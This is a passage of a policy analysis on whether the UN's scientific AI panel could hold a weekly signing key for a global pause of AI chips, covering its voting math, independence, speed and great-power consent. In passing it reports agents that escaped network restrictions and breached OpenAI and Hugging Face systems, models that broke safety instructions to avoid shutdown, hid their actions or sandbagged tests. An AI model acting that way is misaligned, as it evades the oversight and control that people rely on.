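As of early December 2026, the Panel does not appear to have published its members' declarations, a conflict-of-interest policy or rules of procedure, although the United Kingdom asked for its operating procedures in February. Ressa's answer suggests some internal rules exist.

### How many members could stop the chips

Suppose the Panel held a key and its members voted each week on whether to sign. If a signature needed 21 of the 40 votes, any 20 members could stop the chips by withholding theirs. Since up to two members may share a nationality, those 20 could come from as few as 10 countries. If a signature needed 27 votes, or about two-thirds, 14 members from as few as seven countries could stop the chips.

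If a signature needs *T* votes, 41 − *T* members can block it. Those members must have at least half that many nationalities, rounded up. Only three countries currently have a second member, so the membership is more spread out than the resolution requires.

| Votes needed to sign | Members who can stop the chips | Fewest nationalities under the resolution | Fewest nationalities among current members |
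|---|---|---|---|
| 21 of 40 | 20 | 10 | 17 |
| 27 of 40 | 14 | 7 | 11 |
| 30 of 40 | 11 | 6 | 8 |

The last column counts Ressa under the Philippines, as the UN does. She is a citizen of both the Philippines and the United States, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. Counting her as an American would lower each figure by one and give the United States three members, one more than the resolution allows.

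Absences also matter, because under a rule that requires 27 votes in favour, missing the vote has the same effect as refusing. If eight members were travelling or ill, six refusals among the remaining 32 would stop the chips. The Panel could avoid this by signing automatically unless 21 members objected. Stopping the chips would then take 21 objections, whereas under a simple majority it would take 20 members refusing or missing the vote. An absence would then help to keep the chips running.

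Recusal causes a similar problem. If the four company employees stepped aside and the threshold stayed at 27, 10 refusals would block authorization instead of 14. This would make it easier to shut the industry down, even though recusal is meant to remove the industry's influence, unless the threshold fell with the number of voters. If the four instead always voted to sign, they would have little effect on the outcome. Under the 21-vote rule, their opponents would need 20 refusals from the other 36 members (56 percent) rather than from all 40 (50 percent).

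All these figures are based on nationality, which is a poor guide to who might act together. Members serve in a personal capacity, so no government has the right to instruct them. A Finnish professor at Cambridge, for example, has no obvious reason to vote as the Finnish government would like.

The limit of two members per nationality also does not stop a country from influencing members who are not its citizens. The UN lists only two members as American, but at least 11 hold posts at American universities or technology companies. That is three short of the 14 who could stop the chips under the 27-vote rule. Nothing suggests that these members would vote together, and a professor in Colorado and a research director at Meta have different interests. But the US government can put pressure on them, including those who are not American, through research grants, visas and company contracts.

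Pressure on members can also be personal. Ressa told the Assembly that she used to receive an average of 90 hate messages an hour for her journalism, and that her government had tried to jail her. She kept working, but a signing rule should not depend on all 40 members being as brave as she was.

### Influence over the list

Shaping the Secretary-General's list would probably be easier than winning over members one at a time. Anyone who wanted 14 votes from the existing Panel would have to persuade 14 experts, any of whom might tell a journalist. Whoever draws up the list can choose people who already hold the desired view, without breaking a rule or threatening anyone. With about 65 applicants for each seat, a Secretary-General could meet every criterion for expertise, region and gender and still assemble a Panel that was unusually cautious or unusually relaxed about AI.

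In its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), the G77, a bloc of developing countries, said it had always wanted a transparent and merit-based selection. The UN has published the criteria and the result, but not the reviewers' rankings or how many of the members were nominated by governments. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether the list favoured a particular view or set of governments.

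All 40 terms end on 11 February 2029, so a single list could replace the entire Panel. Guterres's successor as Secretary-General will presumably draw up that list, and each permanent member of the Security Council can veto candidates for Secretary-General. If a two-year pause began in early 2028, governments that wanted their chips back could wait for the new appointments. The resolution also leaves open whether members may serve again, so those who hoped to would have a reason to please whoever chose the next Panel.

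Staggered terms would help more under the 21-vote rule than under the 27-vote rule. If the UN replaced a third of the members each year, each year's list would contain 13 or 14 names. A group that size could not stop the chips under the 21-vote rule, but 14 members could under the 27-vote rule.

### The Dialogue has no members to vet

The Dialogue has no fixed members and no voting rule. Participants therefore do not have to disclose their interests, a country or company may send any number of them, and no one can say how many it would take to block a signature.

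Governments could agree to vote in the Dialogue as they do in the Assembly. If all 193 states took part and a signature needed two-thirds of them, 129 would have to vote in favour, and 65 voting against could block the signature and stop the chips. The 134 developing countries that Oweke represented could then approve or block a signature without a vote from the United States or any EU country. Delegates would follow instructions from their capitals, as diplomats should, so a Dialogue with a key would be a negotiation between interested parties. Stricter rules on conflicts of interest would not change that.

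### What evidence would settle the question

Publishing the declarations, the donors' contributions and the selection records would show how many members have stakes in AI companies and how large those stakes are. That might be enough to judge an advisory panel, but it would not show how these members would vote when a signature could cost their employers billions.

A trial year in which the Panel's signatures controlled no chips could help if the Panel recorded each vote and the reasons for it. Organisers could present members with invented emergencies, including some false alarms, and compare the votes of company employees with those of the others. A clear difference would be a strong reason not to give this Panel a key, but finding no difference would be only mildly reassuring, since four employees are a tiny sample and nobody would bother to bribe or threaten them over a trial.

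Better evidence of independence would have to come from work that already affects somebody's interests, and the brief on OpenAI was the Panel's first such work. The Panel could publish a log of everyone outside it who saw a draft or contacted a member while the experts were writing, and any changes that followed. If it did the same for later briefs about other companies and their home governments, outsiders could see whether members gave way under real pressure.

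## Whether either body could decide and sign every week

Even if members were free of pressure from governments and companies, they would still have to reach a decision every seven days, which neither body has ever had to do. The Panel's first nine months give some idea of how quickly 40 people with other jobs can gather evidence and agree on it.

### The first report

The Panel, which the United Nations describes as "designed to move with the technology", first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report 120 days later, on 1 July. That is fast by the standards of international science, but a weekly key holder would have had to sign or refuse 17 times in the same period.

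Ressa told reporters that the Panel's members wrote the text in "about a month and a half". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, or roughly four a week. The members can therefore meet often enough, but they were rushing to finish before the first Dialogue opened on 6 July, and a key holder would have to decide and sign every week for years.

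The members found that AI was improving quickly. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. They also cited a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months.

They wrote that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They knew of no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and noted that models in laboratory tests had broken safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio says that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, on its own or in the hands of malicious users.

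The members call their third main finding the "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but if they wait until it is conclusive, it may be too late to act. The dilemma would be harder for a key holder than for a parliament, which can postpone a vote on a law. A key holder would have to decide whether to sign by a set day, even if the evidence was not yet available.

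Judging by the doubling rate, most of those days would probably be uneventful. If that rate continued, the tasks would become between 3.3 and 8 times longer from one annual report to the next, but only 2 to 4 percent longer from one signature to the next. Members could ordinarily reuse the previous week's judgement about general progress, and the decision would be difficult in weeks when something happened suddenly.

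### Seven to twelve weeks to assess one incident

In the Panel's first summer, between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

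The Panel published that thematic brief, its first, on 21 September. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) dates the Hugging Face breach to July, so the brief appeared seven to twelve weeks later. A key holder that decided weekly and relied on the Panel's assessment would have signed or refused at least seven times before the brief came out.

The Panel was responsible for only part of that delay. It drew on disclosures by both companies and on an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, which reported in August. The Panel therefore published between three and seven weeks after METR finished. It released an "advance unedited version" so that world leaders would have it during their annual week at the General Assembly, which suggests the diplomatic calendar influenced the date.

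The members use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer dependably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio says that three conditions came together that summer in a real system rather than a laboratory: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Besides the lapse in basic security, the members were worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. They left open whether today's safeguards would still work on agents that could understand them and plan around them.

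The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and it does not treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. Scientists can reasonably leave the question open, but a key holder has to sign or refuse. Two members could read the same brief and vote differently in good faith. One might refuse because the three conditions had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The other might sign because people had stopped the agents and ordinary security work might have prevented the breach.

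Outside experts disagreed about the cause of the agents' behavior as well as the odds. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the agents did what their developers had built them to do, given a fixed goal, few legitimate ways of reaching it and weakly enforced rules. They blame the company for the failure and propose making companies legally liable. They also object to treating the agents' written reasoning as a record of motives.

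They understate the weight the Panel gave to ordinary security, which it called the "immediate lesson" in its press release. But if they are right about the cause, stopping every industrial AI chip would have punished hospitals and universities for one company's carelessness. When they published in October, about ten weeks or more after the breach, informed people still disagreed about what kind of failure it had been, and faster drafting would not have resolved that disagreement.

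The Panel's second brief, published on 22 November, covers how countries can build their ability to use AI, which has no bearing on whether to sign. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), its main point is that countries can use existing systems or adapt openly available models instead of building their own. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a notice from a network of UN staff, adds that safety protections are easier to bypass in some languages with little training data. No third brief appears to have followed by early December. The Panel has therefore published three documents in about 40 weeks, and only the September brief assesses a particular event that might have justified a refusal.

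### What the members would know each week

The Panel cannot inspect a laboratory or demand data. Its members wrote that even government experts mostly receive the test results that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Bengio told reporters at the United Nations that companies already use internal models, unavailable to anyone else, to write the code for the next ones. A key holder would have the least information about these internal models, which are the ones it would most need to understand.

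The July breach was hard to keep quiet because it had a victim outside the company that caused it. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the Panel would have depended on OpenAI to report the incident. A key holder in the same position would have kept signing through an unreported emergency, with no way to recognise its mistake.

Access to the models would help only partly. The members noted that some models can detect when they are being tested and could deliberately do worse on tests for dangerous abilities. Researchers are developing ways to look for deception in a model's internal workings, but they need the developer's permission to examine a closed model.

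The Panel has also interpreted its limit to non-military AI strictly, leaving out malicious uses of chemical and biological technologies wherever they touch on the military domain. A weekly judgement by the same members would presumably omit the same uses, unless governments changed the mandate.

### Staff, money and time

The preliminary report lists 21 people in the secretariat, including its coordinator, Amandeep Gill. Nine are rapporteurs from other parts of the UN. Three people edit and help with drafting, three handle communications, three help Gill with coordination, and two handle fundraising and logistics. This division of work is sensible for a body that writes reports, but nobody on the list has the job of guarding a key, running secure equipment or taking calls at night.

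Funding is a weaker point. The UN General Assembly gave the Panel no new budget, so voluntary contributions have to cover whatever the UN's existing resources do not. When the secretariat thanked its donors, it wrote that without them the Panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities", and that dependence is alarming in a prospective key holder.

Even the existing funding is unreliable. On the day the Panel published its report, Guterres complained that governments do not always pay their dues in full and on time. The UN had also been required to return unspent money it had never received, until the Assembly suspended that rule on a trial basis the day before. A late payment does little harm if it delays a report, but it could stop the chips if it left a key holder without staff to sign that week's authorization.

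Weekly decisions would also take up members' time. If reading the evidence and voting took half a day each week, each member would give up 26 unpaid working days a year, on top of their work on the reports. The secretariat would have to cover 168 hours a week to watch for incidents around the clock. That takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so at least five to allow for holidays, and ten if two people must always be present to use the key. Governments could easily afford ten more staff, but that would increase the secretariat's listed staff by almost half.

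ICANN, an international non-profit outside the UN that coordinates the internet's naming system, already does something similar. It has held signing ceremonies about every three months since 2010. Staff and volunteers from several countries use a closely guarded secret key to sign data that computers worldwide rely on to check that internet addresses are genuine. In February 2020 a ceremony took place several days late because a safe would not open. That April, when Covid prevented travel, the participants signed enough material to last nine months.

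Neither problem disrupted the internet, because ICANN signs well ahead. A compute key holder could sign ahead only with care. If it published nine months of signatures in advance, it could not stop the chips during that time. It could instead lock the signatures away and release one each week, but anyone who stole them would have its approval for the rest of the year.

### Two days of Dialogue a year

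The first Dialogue closed on 7 July 2026 and the second opens on 3 May 2027. A key holder deciding weekly would have to make about 43 decisions in the 300 days between them, all while the Dialogue is out of session. At most, the Dialogue could give a person or committee standing instructions for the year, and that person or committee would in practice be the key holder.

### How often a signature would go missing

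Even a well-run signer will occasionally fail to sign because of illness, a power cut or a software fault. Suppose each signer accidentally misses any given week with probability *p*, and all failures are independent. One signer gets through a year without a miss with probability (1 − *p*)^52. The chips need all three signatures every week, so the signers must provide 156 signatures a year, and the chance of at least one accidental halt in that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^156.

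| Weeks a signer misses | One signer, one year | Three signers, one year | Three signers, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 41% | 79% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 14% | 79% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 14% |

A signer that misses one week in 1,000 fails about once in 19 years, which would be an excellent record for a committee. But if the world's industrial AI chips needed signatures from three such signers every week, the chance of an accidental shutdown in any year would still be roughly one in seven. To bring that chance below 1 percent, each signer could miss only about one week in 15,500, or one week in 300 years.

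Assuming that the three signers fail independently exaggerates how often they would cause a halt. If a single cause, such as a worldwide network failure, always knocked out all three together, they would cause no more halts than one signer alone, and the 14 percent figure would fall to 5 percent. But the assumption understates the harm from an attacker, who would choose the week in which a halt did the most damage.

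Many accidental halts would be short, since a late signature would start the chips again. Engineers could also let the chips run until a signer had missed two weeks in a row. Three signers that each missed one week in 100 would then cause a halt in about 1.5 percent of years, instead of 79 percent. Real failures often last longer than a week, so the improvement would be smaller. A deliberate refusal would also take two weeks to stop the chips, instead of the one week Buterin wanted. That delay seems acceptable in exchange for fewer accidental halts, unless the danger is moving very fast.

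### Signing automatically unless the members object

A more thorough remedy is to have equipment sign every week by default, so that the members vote only if somebody proposes to stop.

| What happens that week | If members must vote to sign | If the equipment signs unless they vote to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Most members want the chips to run | Chips run | Chips run |
| Most members want them to stop | Chips stop | Chips stop |
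| The members split evenly | Chips stop | Chips run |
| Too few members take part | Chips stop | Chips run |
| The equipment fails | Chips stop | Chips stop |

The two rules differ only when the members cannot decide. Under automatic signing, a deadlock keeps the chips running, so anyone who wants to prevent a pause can do so by prolonging the debate. Buterin's requirement for three signatures would still let any one body stop the chips by withholding its signature, but if all three signed automatically, a majority of that body's members would first have to agree to stop.

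The Panel's way of working makes such a majority unlikely in the early stages of a danger. Ressa said that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the minimum we all agree on". This is a good way to write a report that governments will trust, but in a body that signs automatically, it would keep the chips running while the evidence was disputed, which is when the evidence dilemma is worst.

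Under this rule the chips would almost certainly have run through the summer of 2026, since the members had nothing of their own to vote on until September. If each signature had required a vote, they would have had to approve at least seven weeks of AI development after the breach without an assessment. Some might have refused, arguably with good reason.

Automatic signing also makes the key harder to protect. A body that signs by hand can keep its key on a disconnected device in a safe. Equipment that signs every week without the members' involvement has to stay switched on and in somebody's care. An intruder who took it over could keep signing after the members had voted to stop, although the other two bodies could still refuse to sign.

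As a compromise, the members could authorise 13 weeks of automatic signatures at a time, so that they voted four times a year instead of 52. A deadlock would still stop the chips when the authorisation expired, but only after weeks of warning. In an emergency, a duty group of perhaps five members could suspend signing for one week while the others were called to vote. Those five people could then idle most of the world's AI compute for a week, and governments would have to decide whether they preferred that risk to a slow response.

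### What a trial could show

A year of weekly practice signatures would be weak evidence of reliability. A signer that missed an average of one week in 18 would still have a 5 percent chance of a perfect year. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a signer misses fewer than one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 signatures without a failure, or 58 years at one a week. Engineers could test the equipment in 125 days by signing once an hour, ideally while colleagues cut the power and pretended to be intruders.

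Judgement needs a different test, because 40 experts cannot deliberate every hour. Organisers could run unannounced drills, including some in August and late December, that give members evidence about an invented incident piece by piece, as it would arrive in a real one. The members would pass if they reached a decision and published their reasons within seven days. No government would have to grant the Panel any power for the drills, and the members wrote in July that the Panel "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States".

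The organisers should run the drills twice. The first round would use the Panel as it is. For the second, governments would fund a permanent duty team through the UN's regular budget, and AI developers would agree to answer the team's questions within two days. If the members then decided in a week what had taken them two months in the first round, the delay would have come from a lack of money and access, which governments could fix. If they were still arguing after two months, the cause would be how 40 experts reach agreement, and a larger staff would not enable the Panel to sign every week.

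## Whether the states that host AI chips would accept a UN signature

Even a UN body that signed on time every week would have no effect unless a few governments made the chips check for its signature. Nvidia and most of its main competitors design their AI chips in the United States, and factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones. China has its own designers and factories. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the large AI clusters they could identify, and China about 15 percent. These shares will have changed since then, but probably not enough to affect the argument.

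Buterin's soft pause needs to cut the world's AI compute by at least 90 percent, so any country with more than a tenth of that compute can defeat it by staying out. On Epoch's figures, the largest possible cut would be 85 percent without China and 25 percent without the United States. General Assembly votes are distributed very differently from compute. Africa has 54 of the 193 seats, but its researchers and developers together have access to fewer than 1,000 GPUs, the processors that run most AI, according to an estimate by the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, cited in Mills (2026), *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*.

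Taiwan is a harder case because it is not a UN member and has no vote in the General Assembly. China, which claims the island, would object if Taiwan joined a treaty in its own name. But US export rules already apply to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a US law requiring the trusted component could cover much of Taiwan's output without any UN decision. This makes US consent more important than any other government's.

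### From consensus to a split vote

In 2024 governments could still agree on UN texts about AI. The United States led the General Assembly's first AI resolution that March, with more than 120 co-sponsors, and China led a second in July, with more than 140. Both passed unanimously, as Mills notes, and neither was binding.

The Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue in August 2025, also without a vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United States demanded a vote at the same meeting on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. The United States therefore probably chose not to demand a vote on the AI text, but that shows only that it did not think the text worth contesting.

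By February 2026 the United States opposed the Panel. It called for a vote on the Panel's members, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against them. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because of the Russian nominee. The US representative objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", which leaves open whether a different panel would have been acceptable. She wanted the UN to concentrate on its "core missions", which she listed as peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

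The first Dialogue, in July, did not settle what its Co-Chairs called the "institutional forms" of AI governance. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares the national statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI policy to rest on international human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. Governments came closest to agreement on wider access to AI. Many participants also asked for some coordination of national rules, but they said very little about which forum should stop AI development from endangering peace or security. Governments would have to agree on that forum before they could choose a signer.

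Then in November Russia introduced a draft resolution in the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions and includes every member state. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, and the full Assembly is due to consider it in December.

Reports of the vote disagree on the number of abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, gives 47. Two Russian reports, the state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) and the newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), give 42. The figure of 47 is more likely to be right because it comes from the UN and brings the number of delegations taking part to 183, in line with 183 and 184 in two other votes on the committee's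 texts. With 42 abstentions, the total would be 178. EconoTimes dates the vote to 25 November, but delegates probably voted on the 24th, because Sputnik published the result shortly before midnight that day in New York.

| Decision | For | Against | Abstained | Took no part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation of the two bodies, August 2025 | No vote | No vote | No vote | No vote |
| Appointment of the Panel's members, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | 72 |
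| Russian draft in committee, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 | 10 |

### What the November vote was about

*UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) calls the result the deepest institutional split on AI that the UN has recorded. The vote count supports that description, but it is weak evidence of whether governments would accept UN authority over AI, because the draft proposed none. According to EconoTimes, the draft presents the UN as a forum for discussing how civilian AI can help development, and it addresses support for the Panel and the Dialogue.

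Several opponents objected to how Russia had gone about it. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The United Kingdom said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy (presumably the 2027 review) before the real discussions had started. Ireland's objection suggests that EU governments accept some UN role in AI.

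The United States objected to the draft's content, saying it favoured particular technologies and approaches. It had made a broader complaint in February, when it called both bodies an overreach. The 57 votes therefore include governments that support the Panel and the Dialogue and at least one that opposes them.

The 79 votes in favour are also hard to interpret. Mexico voted yes but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had given the two bodies, which rules out a signing role unless the Assembly changes those mandates. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of a few states and corporations. But Коммерсантъ reports that his draft excluded military AI, and Russia has asked for the Panel's work to be purely non-military. If every chip needed a UN signature, withholding it would stop Russian military data centres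 too, and nothing Russia has said about the UN's role suggests that it would allow that.

The count does show how hard it would be to pass something more ambitious. The draft won 58 percent of the votes cast for or against. If the Assembly treated a signing role as an important question, which requires a two-thirds majority, the same 57 opponents could defeat it unless at least 35 of the governments that abstained voted for it. Those votes would be hard to win for a text that, unlike this one, would cost some of those governments money.

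### What the main governments want from the UN

The United States wants the UN to stay out of governing AI. On 23 September 2026 France chaired the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes France's argument that the subject belongs in the Council because AI makes knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to obtain. In February the United States had listed peace and security first among the UN's core missions. But the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the meeting that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States therefore seems to object to any UN body having authority over AI, so moving the key from the Panel to a security body would not satisfy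 it.

The United States also has a strategic reason to refuse. Buterin's signature treats every chip alike, but on Epoch's estimate the United States would lose about five times as much AI compute as China. During a pause of one or two years, American companies could not use the advantage they had paid for, while Chinese engineers could keep improving chip factories and power supplies. A US president who believed that China would catch up would see the pause as a concession. That belief might be wrong, since American engineers could do the same work. Neither country would gain much, either, from winning a race to build something it could not control.

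US policy on AI has also changed quickly. President Biden's administration required developers of powerful models to report safety test results to the government. Within days of taking office in January 2025, President Trump ordered officials to remove barriers to AI development. A new administration could similarly withdraw an American promise to obey a UN signature.

China takes nearly the opposite position on the UN, at least in principle. According to Mills, China's "Xiong'an Vision" of October 2026 calls for AI governance centred on the UN, with open-source cooperation that would give developing countries access to frontier AI and a voice in the rules. In February China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". China is asking the UN to spread AI more widely, which does not amount to offering to let the UN switch off Chinese data centres.

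China has also founded its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, most of them low- and middle-income. Mills reports that the organisation emphasises technology transfer and development. Nothing suggests that China wants it to hold a key, but a government asked to accept an international signer would prefer one that it had founded. If the organisation held a key, the United States would have to let a Chinese-led body stop its data centres, because under Buterin's rule a single refusal stops everyone. Giving each bloc a signer it trusts would therefore let each bloc stop the other's AI, even though the arrangement would look like a fair compromise.

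In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that the H20 chips it sold in China could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips do not and should not have kill switches. Both were reacting to a secret or American-controlled switch, while Buterin's would be public and the same for everyone. Even so, the largest designer of AI chips and one of its largest potential markets had both publicly rejected the feature that compute authorization needs.

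The European Union wants the UN to provide independent science and open discussion, while the EU makes its own binding rules. When the Assembly created the two bodies, Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed the Panel's scientific independence and the involvement of people outside government in the Dialogue. The EU's AI Act applies to systems used in Europe wherever their developers are based, with fines of up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. This approach fits an arrangement in which the Panel supplies evidence and someone else acts on it. The EU hosts far less AI compute than the United States, but the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the EU's consent would matter more than its share of compute suggests.

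Finland and Norway have gone further than the EU as a whole. In September 2026 they led a declaration by 22 countries that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". It called for mandatory testing of frontier systems before release and raised the possibility of an oversight body modelled on the IAEA. The declaration is the clearest indication that some governments would consider real international authority over AI. But the United States, China and the United Kingdom did not sign, and as Mills points out, an institution without them would have limited practical effect.

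Developing countries have most of the votes and want a share of the technology. In August 2025 Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, told the United Nations that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations but had not given up its priorities, which included capacity-building and a meaningful part in decisions on AI. Iraq also stressed sovereignty. Cuba similarly said in November that developing countries needed a role in creating AI and setting its rules. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate properly in the second Dialogue.

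These governments might accept a UN signature more readily than the United States would, since they have few chips to lose and would gain a say over everyone else's. But a pause would also stop the cloud services that their hospitals and businesses rent from abroad, which these governments could not replace. A government that has spent years asking for more compute would want something in return for accepting a device that can cut it off, probably guaranteed access while the chips were running.

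### Companies that want to slow down

Some of the strongest calls to slow AI development now come from the companies that own or rent the chips. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, urged developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Stokel-Walker reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, backed the idea but did not help work out the details. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

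This could make consent easier, because governments often resist safety rules on behalf of their industries, and here the industry is asking for some restraint. A company that wants to slow down but fears its competitors should in theory welcome a signature that stops all of them at once, but the companies have proposed measures they would control themselves. Six weeks is also much shorter than the 52 to 104 weeks Buterin has in mind. During a soft pause, a company also could not sell access to the models it had already trained.

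Oweke told Stokel-Walker that technology companies ask governments to act together on AI safety but "have failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discusses it. That is a little harsh, because people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the founding members of an AI commission that the ITU launched in July 2026. But the commission's first meeting called for action on trust, access and practical uses of AI, which are much easier subjects for a chip company than a device that could stop its chips from running.

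Three proposals in the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, the news site Transformer reported in early December 2026. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. None is law. If one passed, the United States would have its own way to block dangerous models, and Congress would have less reason to accept a second one that it did not control. But a UN signature would need some national authority to write the technical standard for the trusted component and punish companies that bypassed it. A Commerce Department regulator could do that work if Congress wanted it to.

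### Whether a serious incident would change the answer

Nighat Dad thinks only a few AI companies and their host states can slow development, but told Stokel-Walker that the UN can keep the rest of the world from being "simply the track" for their race. Oweke thinks any UN role beyond hosting frank discussions depends on persuading the United States and its allies to invest in the organisation, which he calls "an extremely uphill task".

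However, governments formed their present positions before any AI system had caused a disaster, and a disaster might change them. The summer of 2026 was a small test of this. After the Hugging Face breach in July, Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the Security Council meeting that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government health database. The Council took up the subject, and the Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents. But Kratsios rejected global governance of AI on the day of the meeting, so the incidents had evidently not changed the American view of the UN.

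Those incidents did little lasting damage, and a worse one would be a better test. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 suggests what might follow. Within five months, governments adopted a treaty requiring them to tell each other about accidents whose radiation could cross borders, and another on emergency help. A convention on reactor safety followed in 1994. Governments moved fast by diplomatic standards and agreed to share information and review each other's work, but the IAEA still cannot order a country to shut down a reactor.

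Fear of a new technology has also not been enough to make states consent to international control. In 1946, the year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed an international authority that would control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the plan would have let the United States keep the only bombs until the controls were in place. China could object similarly to an AI pause that began while the United States was ahead, and the United States could object that a pause would let China catch up.

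Buterin's scheme also depends on a component that would take years to spread. If a disaster persuaded governments to adopt the scheme, most of the world's chips would still lack the component, and governments would have to stop data centres by ordinary legal order, as they could today. The present evidence favours Dad's view. A serious accident might well lead to a pause, but most likely through an order from Washington or an agreement between Washington and Beijing, which the UN might endorse afterwards.

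This leaves one opening for a UN signer. Two rivals that had agreed to stop would each want to know that the other had stopped, and neither would trust the other to hold the only key. An outside body could be useful to both, as the IAEA is to countries that do not trust each other's nuclear reports. But the two governments would choose the body for that purpose, and they might prefer one that is smaller and less political than one the General Assembly appoints.

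### What would count as consent

A large majority in the Assembly would be poor evidence of consent if the United States or China voted against. A recorded vote with both in favour would be much stronger evidence if the text said that a named body may refuse authorization, that governments will treat its refusal as valid, and that the rule covers military data centres. A text that only "notes" or "welcomes" the Panel's work commits nobody. The consultations on common understandings before the May 2027 Dialogue are an early test. If governments cannot agree there even to study emergency limits on AI compute, they are unlikely to give anyone an authorization key at the review.

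A treaty's withdrawal clause would reveal as much about governments' intentions as their promise to pause. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country leave on three months' notice. If a treaty for a one-year pause had the same clause, a government could give notice on the first day and be free of its obligations nine months before the pause ended. Governments that meant to accept the full pause would agree to a notice period longer than the pause. For the United States to ratify the treaty, two-thirds of the senators present would also have to approve it. In 1999, only 48 of the 100 senators voted for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, even though the United States had already stopped testing.

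National law would be the strongest evidence that a state accepts a UN signature, because chip makers obey it. A serious law would require the component in every industrial AI chip that a company makes, sells or exports, and make bypassing it a crime. It would name the UN body's public key in the technical standard and apply to the armed forces. A government could omit any of these provisions and still claim to support the scheme. For instance, a law that covered exports but exempted chips for domestic use would put foreign customers at a disadvantage by restricting their chips but not the exporting country's own.

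A curious but unconvinced government could start much smaller. It could put the component in one publicly owned data centre, let the Panel's signature control it for a month, and agree in advance to leave the machines off if the signature did not arrive. The trial would have a modest cost and need no treaty, although the Assembly would have to let the Panel take part. One of the 22 countries that signed the September declaration would be a natural host.
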